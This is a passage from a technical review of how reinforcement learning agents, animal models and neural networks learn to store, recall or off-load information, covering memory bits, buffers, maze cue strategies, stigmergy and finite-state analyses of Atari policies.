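A true record can still mislead the agent. Pressing the button a second time turns the force back on, but the saved observation stays the same. The problem is clearer in the recall task, where the agent in the table above had an OA1 memory, with room for one observation and one action. Everything in the memory was true, but it did not show when the agent had done a₂.

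A larger buffer can supply the missing information. If it has room for two actions, it contains only a₂ after the wrong start but both a₁ and a₂ after the right one, so the shortcut is no longer available. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that larger buffers also helped in the gravity domain.

Another remedy is to measure reward over more steps before relying on an estimate. In the recall task, three steps cover the whole run, so the wrong first action gets its true value of 0. In the gravity domain, the same method did far better with 20 steps than with five.

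Toro Icarte and colleagues also tried SARSA(λ) there, with λ set to 0, 0.5 and 1. Agents learned to use the O1 and OA1 memories at every setting. With λ = 1, the agent could use a bit properly, though its performance remained unstable. This fits the cart experiments and suggests that agents in Well World might have done better with a different learning rule, but neither team tested this.

### Bits, buffers and recurrent networks

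Toro Icarte and colleagues then compared the memories on six larger tasks. They trained all the agents with PPO, a widely used method that changes the policy in small steps, and ran each combination 30 times.

Two of the tasks took place in three rooms joined by a hallway. In one, pressing a button made a cookie appear in one of two rooms, and the agent had to find it and then return to press the button again. In the other, the agent had to fetch two keys, one at a time, to open two doors. The right direction to take in the hallway depended on what the agent had seen earlier, but the hallway looked the same regardless. Agents whose memory could hold six observations solved both tasks, while agents with an LSTM did no better than a random policy.

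On the two grid tasks where LSTM agents often failed, every run with a buffer of three observations found a good policy. In the other tasks, the Atari games Pong and Seaquest, agents saw only one frame at a time. The selective buffer was about as good as an automatic one in Pong and beat the LSTM in Seaquest. The version that also stored actions did badly in both games under PPO, but did well in Pong with another algorithm.

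Overall, the new buffers also did better than bits. Long returns alone were evidently not enough to make bits work well, since PPO measured reward over as many as 2,048 steps in the hallway tasks. Bits may have done worse partly because they give the agent more choices. With four moves and six bits, the agent has 256 combinations of move and write at every step, compared with eight for a buffer, where its only memory decision is whether to save.

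The comparison with the LSTM is weaker evidence. In the hallway tasks, the LSTM used returns over 128 steps and a different learning rate, although Toro Icarte and colleagues report that these settings worked slightly better for it than others they tried. Six tasks are too few to show that selective buffers are better than recurrent networks in general.

### Why success is not guaranteed

Shortcuts come from inaccurate estimates, but even an agent with perfect estimates can get stuck. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove this with a task of two steps and four actions, in which the reward depends on both choices.

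| First action | Then 0 | Then 1 | Then 2 | Then 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | −5 | 0.5 |
| Average | −1.25 | 0.5 | −2.375 | 0.5625 |

The best sequence is 0 then 2, which earns a reward of 1. The agent has some bits of memory, knows the exact value of every choice under its current policy, and changes that policy in small steps. It starts by acting and writing to memory at random.

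The agent writes its bits at random, so they do not show which action came first, and the agent can only judge its second action by the averages in the bottom row. There, action 3 looks best and action 2 looks worst, although action 2 is the best choice after action 0. As a first action, 1 looks better than 0, with an estimated value of 0.29 against −0.92. The agent moves toward doing 1 and then 3, which makes that combination look better still, and it ends up with 0.75.

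The proof holds for any number of bits, though it assumes that the agent always breaks ties between equally good writes in the same way. Multiplying all the rewards by a large enough constant can make the loss as large as one likes. The proof shows that an agent can fail even with enough memory and perfect estimates, but it doesn't show how often agents fail in practice.

On this task, an agent with an OA1 memory found the best sequence because it saved its first action and could tell from it what to do next. But Toro Icarte and colleagues built another task on which OA1 fails. The agent takes three actions, each 0 or 1. The sequence 0, 1, 0 earns 3, while any sequence that begins 1, 0 earns −100. With only a 1 in memory, the agent cannot tell whether it did 1 first or second. It therefore learns from its early random attempts to avoid 0 after 1 and never settles on the best sequence. A larger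 buffer solved the problem in that task.

### Later work on learning to write

The failure of the bit in Well World led Gorski to plan a broader comparison of bit memory, gated memory and an associative memory modelled on human episodic memory in a series of T-mazes. The mazes would vary in how long the agent had to remember something, how much it had to remember and how many of its actions depended on what it remembered. Gorski would then alter the memories one feature at a time to find which features made them learnable. The plan contains no results. Gorski later wrote a doctoral dissertation at the University of Michigan with the same title, *Learning to Use Memory*.

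Researchers who model the brain face the same problem. Todd, Niv and Cohen, in *Learning to use Working Memory in Partially Observable Environments through Dopaminergic Reinforcement*, write that learning to use working memory is itself difficult, and that this is often neglected. They build on models in which dopamine trains the brain to control a gated memory. Young (2019), in *Learning What to Remember*, studies agents that must choose what to store as they go, because their full history can be too long to keep.

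More recent work suggests that too much structure can also hurt. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* tests whether agents can replace old information as well as keep it. Agents that could learn when to forget did better than agents with rigidly structured memories. This is consistent with the earlier results, since an agent with an Ok memory also learns when to save and so what to push out. But it means that restricting what an agent can write is useful only if the agent can still update its memory when the task changes.

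Assigning credit to the right memory write is still a problem in much larger systems. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) trains a language model to write its own long-term memory. It bases part of the reward on how much each write contributed, whereas some earlier systems gave every write the same credit for a correct final answer.

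## How can an agent tell two cues apart by storing only one?

Lloyd and colleagues gave simulated agents a task with two cues and a gated memory, which holds only true records. Most of the agents learned to store only one of the cues. If their memory held a view of the corridor instead, they treated that view as the other cue.

### The rats and the model

Lloyd and colleagues wanted to know whether simple learning models with a gated memory would learn a rule the way rats do. They trained six rats in a maze where the experimenters controlled the first turn, left or right, into a long central arm. At the far end, the rat could turn either way and got a reward for repeating the first turn. Each rat needed at least 17 sessions, or about 600 trials, to reach the target of three sessions with at least 85% of choices correct. The experimenters then reversed the rule, rewarding the rat for turning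 the opposite way from the first turn.

The model reduces the maze to a few steps: the guided turn, several identical views of the central arm, and the choice point. The memory holds one observation and starts each trial empty. One learner, the gating agent, decides at each step whether to overwrite it. A second learner, the motor agent, picks the turn at the choice point. Both base their choices on the current view and the memory content. A correct turn earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, so using the memory is not penalized.

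Lloyd and colleagues built one version of the model with SARSA and another with Actor-Critic, a method that learns how good each situation is and, separately, how strongly to prefer each action. They tuned both versions to need as many sessions before the reversal as the rats did.

### Remembering both turns or only one

Both versions found two kinds of solution, which Lloyd and colleagues call "remember both" and "remember one". These differ only on trials that begin with the cue that the "remember one" agent does not store. The table shows a trial with a left cue and three corridor views, for an agent that remembers both turns and one that remembers only right turns.

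| The agent sees | Remember both: memory, then action | Remember one: memory, then action |
|---|---|---|
| Guided left turn | empty, store the view | empty, leave it empty |
| Corridor | left turn, keep | empty, store the view |
| Corridor | left turn, keep | corridor, keep |
| Corridor | left turn, keep | corridor, keep |
| Choice point | left turn, so turn left | corridor, so turn left |

After a right cue, both agents store the right turn, keep it in memory down the corridor and turn right. The second agent can therefore treat a corridor view in memory as a sign that the cue was left, even though the corridor looks the same on every trial. After a left cue, it can also end up with a corridor view in memory by storing the left turn and then overwriting it. In Lloyd and colleagues' published example, the agent became more likely to store the left turn during training, but less likely to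 keep it.

The natural reading of the task is that the agent must remember both cues. Two of the same researchers, Matthew Jones and Rafal Bogacz, later worked on a hand-built model of a very similar maze. That model, described in *Computational modeling and analysis of hippocampal-prefrontal information coding* (Jahans-Price, Gorochowski and colleagues, 2014), has a separate group of memory neurons for each direction.

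Lloyd and colleagues call both strategies viable and describe neither as a fault, so "remember one" is unintended only in the sense that it differs from the obvious solution. It also does not reduce the agent's reward, whereas the agents in Well World that used retrieval as a flag had to make extra trips.

### Why most agents kept only one cue

To see how common each strategy was, Lloyd and colleagues ran each tuned model 100 times and checked what was in memory at the choice point in the final session. They counted an agent as remembering left if its memory held "left turn" on more than two-thirds of the trials with a left cue, and applied the same rule to right. They classed agents that remembered both cues as "remember both", those that remembered only one as "remember one", and those that remembered neither as "other". About 70% of the SARSA runs and 80% of the Actor-Critic runs ended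 in "remember one".

The threshold makes these labels approximate. An agent that kept the right cue on 95% of trials and the left cue on 60% would count as "remember one", even though it usually had the left cue available.

Lloyd and colleagues attribute the result partly to the number of possible strategies. An agent can remember only left, only right, or both, so two of the three strategies are "remember one". If each were equally likely, 67% of runs would end in "remember one". The SARSA figure is close to that. The Actor-Critic figure is higher, and a gap that large would arise by chance in fewer than 1% of sets of 100 runs.

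But there is no reason to expect learning to pick each strategy equally often, and the count depends on what counts as a separate strategy. Suppose the gating agent always responds the same way to a given view and memory content. There are then nine ways of running the memory that leave different contents at the choice point after the two cues. One keeps both cues, six keep one, and two keep neither. In one of those last two, the agent overwrites a left turn with a corridor view, but after a right turn it leaves the memory empty until the choice point. By this count, "remember one" still accounts for 67% of the strategies, but "remember both" accounts for only 11%.

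How the agents learn may explain more than the counting does. Early in training, the gating agent stores and keeps observations more or less at random. With three corridor views, a cue is still in memory at the choice point on only one trial in 16. The memory usually holds a corridor view, which at this stage gives no information about the cue, so the agent is right half the time. Keeping either cue would raise its expected reward from 0.5 to 1.

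Suppose the agent happens to get better at keeping the right cue first. It keeps the right cue on 90% of right trials, but the left cue on only 50% of left trials. When memory holds a corridor view instead of a cue, the cue was left 83% of the time (0.5 out of 0.5 + 0.1), so the motor agent learns to turn left. Losing the left cue then barely reduces the reward, while losing the right cue usually forfeits all of it. The gating agent therefore keeps improving on right trials but gains little reward by improving on left ones.

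This account is an inference from the model's design, and Lloyd and colleagues did not test it. If small random differences early on decide which cue gets ahead, that would explain why agents with identical settings ended up with different strategies. Lloyd and colleagues make a related point when they describe the model as two agents that have to coordinate. Such systems often have several stable outcomes, and here the two learners only need to assign the same meaning to a corridor view in memory.

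### What the reversal tested

The rats learned the reversed rule faster than the original one. The SARSA agents did too on average, though many took longer than the slowest rat. The Actor-Critic agents fell well below chance after the reversal and needed about as many sessions to learn the new rule as they had needed for the first.

These results do not show whether the agent remembers both cues or only one, because neither strategy requires it to store anything different under the new rule. An agent that remembers both cues has to swap its responses to "left turn" and "right turn", while one that remembers only the right cue has to swap its responses to "right turn" and "corridor". In both cases, the motor agent has to change two responses and the gating agent does not have to change any.

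How fast the agent learned the reversed rule depended on whether the learning algorithm left the memory rule unchanged while it corrected the turns. Both algorithms use eligibility traces, which mark recent choices and determine how much each choice's value changes when a reward arrives or fails to arrive. The turn comes right before the reward, and most memory choices come earlier. In the tuned SARSA model, the traces faded to 3% of their size at each step, so a wrong turn mainly changed the value of the turn. When Lloyd and colleagues refitted the model with traces that did not fade, it no longer learned the reversed rule faster.

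The Actor-Critic model had a different problem. Its action values could grow beyond the range from 0 to 1, so it had more to unlearn, and its memory rule became unstable in the meantime. When its values were limited to that range, it also learned the reversed rule faster than the original one.

### When storing one cue would fail

Other changes to the task should affect the two strategies differently. Lloyd and colleagues did not test these changes, so the predictions below are based on how the model works.

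One such change is to stop emptying the memory between trials. Suppose an agent that remembers only right turns has just finished a right trial, and the next cue is left. If it handles left cues by not storing them, the old right turn stays in memory and the agent goes the wrong way. An agent that remembers both replaces the old cue with the new one every time. (The other version of "remember one", which stores the left turn and then overwrites it, would also survive.)

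In the chained T-mazes in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, each new cue cancels the last. Agents with one type of structured memory always succeeded in a single corridor of length five, but completed only 23% of runs with ten such corridors. The experiments do not show what these agents stored, so the drop may be unrelated to storing only one cue.

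A third cue would also cause trouble for the agent that stores only the "right" cue. Suppose the new cue means "go straight on", and neither agent stores it at first. The agent that stores only "right" would reach the choice point with a corridor view in memory after both the "left" cue and the new one, so it would have to learn to store one of them. The agent that stores both "left" and "right" would have a corridor view in memory only after the new cue, so it would just have to learn a new response at the choice point.

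On average, accidental overwriting hurts "remember one" no more than "remember both". Suppose random actions erase a stored cue on 20% of trials. An agent that remembers both cues has to guess on those trials, so it is correct 90% of the time. An agent that remembers only the right cue is correct on every left trial and wrong on 20% of right trials, which also comes to 90%. Random overwriting during training therefore does not favor switching to "remember both".

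The two agents differ in which trials they get wrong, since the one that remembers only the right cue makes all of its mistakes on right trials. That would matter if those mistakes were especially harmful, or if the agent could go back and look at the cue again. An agent that remembers both cues could learn to go back when it finds a corridor view in memory, because that view is a sign that it has lost the cue, whereas for an agent that remembers only the right cue, the same view normally means "left".

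### A missing match as a signal

In 2021, Kruijne, Bohte and colleagues presented WorkMATe, a later model of learned gating that used absence in a more elaborate way. This neural network has two memory blocks that each hold one item. It also receives signals for how well the current picture matches each block and how much time has passed.

One of its tasks came from experiments with monkeys. The agent sees picture A and then picture B, and has to respond when the two appear again in the same order. In the sequence A, B, A, B, it should respond to the fourth picture. If the third or fourth picture is wrong, it should wait for the sixth, when A and B have appeared again in the right order.

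The sequence A, B, C, B is the hardest. The third picture shows that the order is wrong, but the network cannot record the mismatch, and the fourth picture matches the B in memory. Many successful agents solved this by replacing the stored B with C. When B then appeared, it matched nothing in memory, so the agent withheld its response. The agent had overwritten a correct record so that the lack of a match at the fourth picture would indicate the earlier mismatch. At the sixth picture, it could rely on its sense of time.

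Kruijne and colleagues call this the "memorized mismatch" strategy and treat it as a legitimate solution. Other agents used information about when they had stored an item. Kruijne and colleagues identified both strategies by inspecting trained agents, but do not report how common each was.

WorkMATe also somewhat supports the idea that the number of workable strategies matters. On a task that required remembering only one picture, agents with one memory block took a median of about 25,100 trials to learn, while agents with two to four blocks took about 12,600. Kruijne and colleagues point out that spare blocks increase the number of memory strategies that work. One agent, for instance, used its spare block to store a fixation mark irrelevant to the task.

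### Do animals do the same?

Lloyd and colleagues suggest that rats, too, may differ in how they use what they remember, but their behavioural data do not show which strategy any rat used. Jahans-Price and colleagues analysed recordings from 155 neurons in trained rats and found 12 whose activity while the rat was in the central arm depended on where it had started. These neurons evidently carried some record of the first turn, but firing more after a right turn than after a left one is compatible with either strategy.

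*Spatial preferences account for inter-animal variability* (2022) offers another explanation for differences between rats, attributing them, in a different maze task, to preferences for particular places. In the same study, a learning agent with a perfect memory of its previous location learned far more slowly than the average rat, so memory alone did not explain how the rats learned.

Psychologists have looked in pigeons for a strategy like "remember one", which they call "single-code/default". A bird using it learns a specific response to one cue and gives a default response to all others. Pinto and Queiroz (2024), in *Exploring boundary conditions of the single-code/default strategy in pigeons*, trained birds on tasks with three, five and seven cues. In each task, one response was correct after a single cue, and the other was correct after all the rest. These tasks should favour a default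 more strongly than the rats' maze does, because with seven cues a default replaces six separate rules.

After training, Pinto and Queiroz added a delay between the cue and the choice. A bird that uses a default rule should give the default answer once it has forgotten the cue. Only one of eight birds preferred the default answer with three cues, one of seven with five cues and three of seven with seven cues. An earlier study by Clement and Zentall, also with five cues, had found a stronger preference, possibly because its birds had at least four times as much training as those in Pinto and Queiroz's five-cue task.

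The three birds that preferred the default answer in the seven-cue task also chose it on 86% of trials with a cue they had never seen. When there was no cue, the birds as a group chose the default answer only 47% of the time, which is no different from chance. The birds that had a default rule seem to have applied it to any cue other than the special one, but not to the absence of a cue.

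## When does an agent keep information in the world instead of in its memory?

Lloyd and colleagues modelled a corridor that looked the same everywhere, so their agents had to store at least one cue. In a wider corridor, an agent can solve the same kind of maze without storing anything. After a cue for "left", it moves to the left wall and follows it to the junction, then turns toward the wall beside it. After a cue for "right", it does the same along the right wall. This is off-loading, which means keeping information in the surroundings, in this case in the agent's own position, instead of in internal memory.

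Off-loading works because an agent's actions partly determine what it sees later. Suppose an agent in the wide corridor goes to the left wall after a left cue and at no other time. It then sees that wall only when the reward is on the left. The junction no longer looks the same after both cues, so a memoryless policy is enough.

An agent can also off-load information without taking extra steps. An agent that has to finish on the left must move left at some point, and in a grid world moving early usually takes no more steps than moving late. The agent then earns no more reward by keeping the cue in memory instead.

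### The floor-memory experiment

Déletang and colleagues at DeepMind built a T-maze with a wide corridor to find out where an agent keeps a cue. The agent sees only the tiles next to it. A grass tile at the start means the reward is at the left end of the maze, and a sand tile means it is at the right.

Two agents were trained, one with a layer of LSTM memory cells and one with no memory layer. The second agent's actions could therefore depend only on its current view. Both agents nearly always found the reward, and they took similar routes. Midway through a run, each agent was on the cued side of the corridor at least 98% of the time. An observer could not tell from their behavior which one was using a memory.

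Déletang and colleagues therefore intervened in a random half of the runs. When the agent was near the end of the corridor, they pushed it to the opposite wall and let it continue. An agent that remembered the cue should cross back, while an agent that relied on the nearest wall should carry on to the wrong end. They used 1,000 runs for each case to estimate how often the agent reached the correct end.

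| Cue and intervention | Agent with LSTM | Agent without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Grass, no push | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Sand, no push | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| Grass, pushed to the right wall | 99.6% | 10.7% |
| Sand, pushed to the left wall | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The 99.6% probably represents a perfect score, because the estimation method in effect adds one imaginary success and one failure to each count. If there were about 250 runs for each combination of cue and push, success in all of them would give 251/252, or 99.6%, and success in none would give 1/252, or 0.4%.

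The original table lists the case of grass and a push to the right as P(T = l | do(P = r), F = g). Here F is the floor tile at the start, P is the agent's side of the corridor and T is the end it reaches. The "do" means that the experimenters put the agent on the right. Without it, the expression would describe undisturbed runs in which the agent saw grass and went right anyway. Those made up less than 2% of the undisturbed runs with grass, and they may have been unusual in other ways, for example because the agent had responded wrongly to the cue.

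In the causal model behind the table, the cue can affect the final turn either through the agent's position or directly, and the direct route requires memory. In undisturbed runs, the cue and the position almost always agree, so the data don't show which route the agent used. The push makes them disagree. The LSTM agent still went where the cue had indicated, so it must have remembered the cue. The other agent went where its new position indicated.

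The agent that off-loaded had no memory to use instead, which limits the warning about off-loading that Déletang and colleagues draw from this experiment. The experiment shows that an agent can solve a memory task without a memory, but not that an agent with a memory would leave it unused. The one agent that had a memory did use it, and it also walked along the cued side, so following a wall is not in itself evidence of off-loading.

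### Robots that had a memory but relied on position

Some evidence suggests that agents with a memory may not use it for the cue. Suau's agents could look back at a cue but came to steer by the path they had taken. Carvalho and Nolfi (2016) describe another case in more detail in *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*. They used artificial evolution instead of reinforcement learning, copying the robots' neural networks with random changes and keeping the copies that ended their trials closer to the target.

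The simulated robots had to make two turns to reach one of four destinations. Two green objects in the first corridor, each on the left or the right, indicated the turns. Carvalho and Nolfi evolved each of three kinds of network ten times. They then moved the best robot of each kind, in the middle of a trial, to a position and heading that normally led to a different destination.

| Network | Correct destination, undisturbed | After the robot was moved |
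|---|---|---|
| No internal memory | 71.7% | Almost never recovered |
| Neurons that keep some of their earlier activity | 92.8% | Almost never recovered |
| The same neurons, connected to one another | 96.3% | Recovered in 60% of cases |

The robots without connected neurons went to the destination that matched their new position in 98% of cases, whether or not they had internal memory. Memory still improved performance. The robot with simple memory neurons used them to approach the green objects more consistently and to filter out sensor noise, but it kept information about its destination in its position and heading. However, those neurons may have been unable to hold a cue for long, because they were not connected to one another.

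The robot with connected neurons is therefore more informative. It could keep some information about its destination internally, but only briefly. When Carvalho and Nolfi held it in its new position for one second, it recovered in only 20% of cases, and when they held it for three seconds, it never recovered. It seems to have used its memory as a brief backup for its position rather than as a lasting record of the cues.

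One of Carvalho and Nolfi's two explanations is that a robot has to react to nearby walls in any case. If it chose its turns from memory, it would also have to learn when a remembered "turn left" should override avoiding the wall on its left. A robot that is already in the right position can follow the same simple rules everywhere.

The other explanation is that a robot does slightly better on a left turn if it drifts left beforehand. Evolution therefore favours robots that start drifting earlier and earlier, until they start at the green object itself. They then respond to the cue without delay, so they don't need to remember it.

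Agents given the same task can differ in how much they rely on the world. An abstract for a talk at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences, *Information and dynamics in brain body environment systems*, describes agents that saw two falling objects in turn and had to catch the second only if it was smaller than the first. Some evolved strategies that relied heavily on the body and its surroundings, while others hardly used them.

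### Using movement to measure time

A sequence of actions can also hold information. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained agents to reproduce a length of time. An agent looked at a simulated screen and could only move its gaze. Two flashes marked an interval of 167 to 1,667 milliseconds, and the agent then had to wait for the same length of time before looking at a target.

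An agent with an LSTM performed almost perfectly. It kept its gaze nearly still between the flashes, while activity in its memory cells rose steadily. After the second flash, the activity fell, reaching its starting level when it was time to respond.

An agent with no memory also learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately. After the first flash, it moved its gaze along the same path on every trial, so it got further during longer intervals. At the second flash, it switched to another path, which took about as long as the interval to reach the target. Its current view depended on where it was looking, and that view was enough for it to choose the next movement.

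Deverett and colleagues call this "autostigmergy", because the agent's own interactions with its surroundings act as its memory. They point to a study in which rats trained to wait a set time developed a fixed routine of movements that filled the interval. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* lists autostigmergy alongside recurrent networks as a memory mechanism in reinforcement learning.

In this task, unlike in the robots' maze, the agent with internal memory used it for the information that mattered, possibly because doing so took little learning. When Deverett and colleagues gave an LSTM random connections and never trained them, the agent did as well as with a normal LSTM. The untrained network's state presumably already changed in a regular way over time, so the agent only had to learn how to respond to it. In the maze, the robots were already reacting to the walls, so it was easier to keep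 the information in their position. Agents may use whichever store takes less learning, although no one has tested this by comparing the two tasks directly.

Off-loading information to the world can be hard to learn. Early gaze movements help the agent only later, because of where they leave it. When Deverett and colleagues calculated learning updates from chunks of 10 steps instead of 100, the agent without memory did much worse, but the LSTM agent did not.

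### Leaving marks

An agent can also store information by changing its surroundings. Peshkin and colleagues call this stigmergy, and give the examples of writing a shopping list, tying a string around a finger and leaving a book by the door. In each case, a person changes what they will see later so that they can act correctly without remembering. Peshkin and colleagues describe their memory bits the same way, as an external memory that the agent reads and writes.

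A memory bit and an agent's position are nearly the same to the learning algorithm, because both are parts of its input that it can change through its actions. But designers supply the bit specifically as a memory, while the position has other uses and may become a memory by accident.

Chandrasekharan and Stewart (2004), in *Reactive Agents Learn to Add Epistemic Structures to the World*, tested whether agents would learn to leave marks when marking slowed them down. Ten Q-learning agents travelled between a home and a target on a 30-by-30 grid. Each could mark a square as resembling home or the target, but had to stand still for a step to do it. The marks spread to neighbouring squares and faded. The agents received a reward of −1 at every step, except for 0 when they returned home from the target.

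At first, these agents did slightly worse than agents that could not leave marks. By the end, they needed about 150 steps for a round trip, compared with 300 for the others. They spent 58% of their time making marks, so they moved in only about 63 of the 150 steps.

The agents were not a pure case of external memory, because each had a small built-in memory of whether it had reached the target and how long ago it had last made a mark. They also shared the grid, so an agent could follow marks that others had left. Two of the five actions only made marks, so the designers had provided for this use, though they did not reward it.

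External markers can be easier to use than internal memory. In *Use of External Markers by Reactive Agents as an Easier Evolutionary Route Toward Memory*, Mahato, Kaliyur and colleagues evolved agents to catch two balls that fell at different speeds. The slow ball went out of sight while an agent was catching the fast one, so the agent needed a record of the slow ball's position. Agents that could drop and detect markers learned to catch both balls in all 150 runs, after an average of 11 generations. Recurrent networks succeeded in 36% of runs, after an average of 59 generations in those runs. The comparison favours the markers to some extent, because the agents that used them started with the sensors and output they needed, while the recurrent networks had to evolve suitable connections.

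In both of these studies, the agents had to choose to leave a mark, but Martin and colleagues studied traces that appear without such a choice. Their agents all had to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid and acted only on their current view. In one experiment, a visible trail formed wherever an agent went and then gradually faded. In others, the grid contained a fixed path.

In this study, memory meant the number of adjustable weights an agent needed to estimate the value of its actions. With no path, the simpler type of agent needed at least 256 weights per action to reach the goal. When the shortest path was visible, an agent with 16 weights earned more reward than an agent with 64 weights without it. An agent's own fading trail also tended to raise reward, but the reduction in weights was statistically significant at only one of the five sizes tested. These results are about how much an agent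 has to learn, so they do not show that the trail replaced a memory of a particular event.

Martin and colleagues also give a formal account. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees an earlier one:

P(O_t′ = o′ | O_t = o) = 1, for some earlier time t′ and some different observation o′.

When a reader folds the corner of a page, the folded corner is an artifact, because seeing it guarantees that the reader saw that page unfolded before. If a history contains an artifact, one can provably remove at least one observation from the history without losing any information about what the agent will observe next.

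Under this definition, the wall an agent walks to in the floor-memory maze is not a record of the cue, because the agent could walk to the left wall after either cue. The wall carries information about the cue only while the agent follows its policy and nobody moves the agent. Martin and colleagues leave such uncertain traces to future work, although position in a corridor is one of them.

### Is off-loading a fault?

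Déletang and colleagues call off-loading "undesired" and warn that it can lead to fragile behaviour or even catastrophic failures. Their agent without memory found the reward in at least 97.7% of ordinary runs, with no sign that a single sideways push would make it fail almost every time.

But any form of memory can be disrupted. The push changed the agent's position, and only one of the two agents stored the cue there. Erasing the contents of the LSTM instead would probably have ruined the other agent's performance. Whether off-loading is fragile in practice depends on which kind of disturbance is more likely. A robot in a crowded building may often get bumped, while a simulated agent in a fixed maze never will.

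Small errors in position can also correct themselves. In Carvalho and Nolfi's maze, a robot's reactions to the walls usually steered it back when it drifted slightly off course. A wrong value in a memory bit, by contrast, stays until the agent changes it.

Others see off-loading as efficient. Polani (2011), in *An Informational Perspective on How the Embodiment Can Relieve Cognitive Burden*, starts from the idea that processing information uses up an organism's resources. If so, organisms should process only as much as they need to do well enough, and rely on their surroundings for the rest. *Externalizing Internal State* adds that a robot has to update some internal records whenever the world changes, which it can avoid by keeping that information in the world, where it is already up to date.

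This argument is strongest for facts about the present state of the world. It is weaker for a cue that has disappeared, because the only information about it left in the world is what the agent's own movements have preserved. An agent's position can also store only a limited amount of information. Carvalho and Nolfi's robot without memory had to distinguish four destinations by its position and heading. On trials where the correct route was left and then right, it got the second turn wrong 47% of the time.

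If designers want an agent to use its internal memory, they might try to prevent it from keeping information in the world. Carvalho and Nolfi did this by narrowing the corridors to 29 centimetres, for robots 17 centimetres wide. Most robots then learned to reach only one of the four destinations. In another experiment, they kept the wide corridors but nudged the robots at random throughout every trial. These robots also did much worse than the original ones, even when tested without nudges.

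Nudging the robots in only half of the trials worked better. Under normal conditions, the best robot from this experiment did about as well as the best original robot. It usually recovered after the experimenters moved it to the wrong position, even if they held it there for three seconds. It relied on its position to store information unless the position became unreliable, in which case it used its internal memory.

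Carvalho and Nolfi conclude that learning to off-load helped the robots develop internal memory. In the most successful run, the robots did learn to solve undisturbed trials first. But another experiment gives evidence against this explanation. Starting the nudges only after 2,000 generations, which gave the robots plenty of time to learn to off-load, did not produce significantly better results than nudging from the start. The mixture of disturbed and undisturbed trials may have mattered more than the order in which the robots learned the two strategies.

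## What do neural networks with memory learn to store and recall?

For the mazes described so far, designers could briefly state what the agent should remember, such as the well where it last drank or the cue at the start of the corridor. Designers of larger neural networks usually can't, because nobody assigns meanings to the numbers in a recurrent network's memory before training. A transformer, a network that draws on a stored window of recent inputs, has no rule about which of them to use. The activity traces stored in a network's episodic memory are also unlabeled.

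The designers therefore often intend only that the network remember whatever helps, and by that standard every use of memory that earns reward is intended. It is more useful to ask whether the researchers expected the use and whether it would still work if the task changed. Some networks used their memory as planned. Others found a use that nobody planned but that solved the problem, and some took shortcuts that worked only because of a quirk in the training task.

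### Learning when to recall

*A neural network model of when to retrieve and encode episodic memories* (Lu, Hasson and Norman, 2022) addresses a question close to Gorski and Laird's, but uses a neural network instead of a table of values. It aims to explain when people store and recall memories while following a story. The network has an LSTM, which tracks current events, and an episodic memory, which holds snapshots of the LSTM's activity. At each step, the network sets a gate that controls how strongly it recalls the stored snapshots.

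The network has to predict what happens next in a 16-step event. Each step has four possible outcomes, so there are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible events. Fixed features of the situation determine the outcomes; in one example, the weather determines whether a barista is happy. At every step the network sees one randomly chosen feature and makes a prediction. It gets a reward if it is right, a penalty if it is wrong, and nothing if it answers "don't know".

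Before the test event, the network had stored one snapshot from an event with the same features and another from an unrelated event. In one condition, Lu and colleagues erased the LSTM's state just before the test to imitate a day's delay. The network then opened its gate much wider than when its state was intact. It opened the gate less if it had recently seen the feature it needed. It had learned to search its memory when it was uncertain, since recalling the wrong event could overwrite correct information. When wrong predictions carried a higher penalty, it waited for more features before recalling anything.

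Lu and colleagues intended this use. They built the gate so that the network could learn when to recall, and the timing of its recall matched brain recordings of people who watched a television episode in two parts. But they set much of the system by hand. They chose where each event ended and how snapshots competed for recall, and they had the network store snapshots at the last step of each event.

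When Lu and colleagues also stored a snapshot halfway through each event, the network's predictions got worse. The network recalled the halfway snapshot more strongly than the complete one, even though the halfway snapshot contained fewer features. The LSTM's state depended far more on the time within an event than on which event it was, so early in a new event it matched the halfway snapshot more closely. The network had to keep track of time to make its predictions in the right order, and a side effect was that time also governed what it recalled. Training the network with the extra snapshots did not remove the problem.

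Lu and colleagues would also like the network to learn when to store, but they expect this to be difficult because storing something helps only much later, and only if the network also recalls it well. Agents in Well World faced much the same problem when they had to learn both to write a bit and to act on it.

*Flexible Prefrontal Control over Hippocampal Episodic Memory for Goal-Directed Generalization* (Zheng, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that searches small mazes for a hidden target. Each maze has an identifying code. In some experiments, the code changed in a consistent way when the agent returned to a maze, so searching memory for a similar code no longer found the right episode. The agent then did better if it could learn how to label its memories and how to form the cue for finding them. A fixed rule still stored one memory at the end of each trial.

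### Atari games that a network could play without looking

In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) looked for the strategies that recurrent networks had learned in six Atari games. They passed each network's memory and observations through units limited to the values −1, 0 and 1. This turned the network into a finite-state machine, which is a list of states, each with an action, and rules for moving between states after each observation. They then used a standard algorithm to merge states where doing so didn't change the machine's behaviour.

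| Game | States after merging | Distinct observations | What the action depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3–4 | 10–12 | Current observation only |
| Freeway | 1 | 1 | Nothing: always "up" |
| Bowling | 24–33 | 1 | Number of steps taken |
| Boxing | 13–14 | 79–119 | Both memory and observation |
| Breakout | 8–11 | 27–30 | Both |
| Space Invaders | 6–12 | 27–35 | Both |

The machines for Pong, Freeway and Bowling scored exactly as well as the original networks. In Bowling, the machine ran through an opening sequence of actions and then repeated a loop, whatever was on the screen. The machines for Breakout and Space Invaders are less reliable evidence of how the original networks worked, because they scored well below them. In Breakout, the best machine scored 423 and the network 773.

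Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that merging states could be misleading. They searched the unmerged machines for decision points, where the next state depended on the observation. They then removed the branches at these points one by one and checked whether the score fell. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score, which left a fixed sequence of actions.

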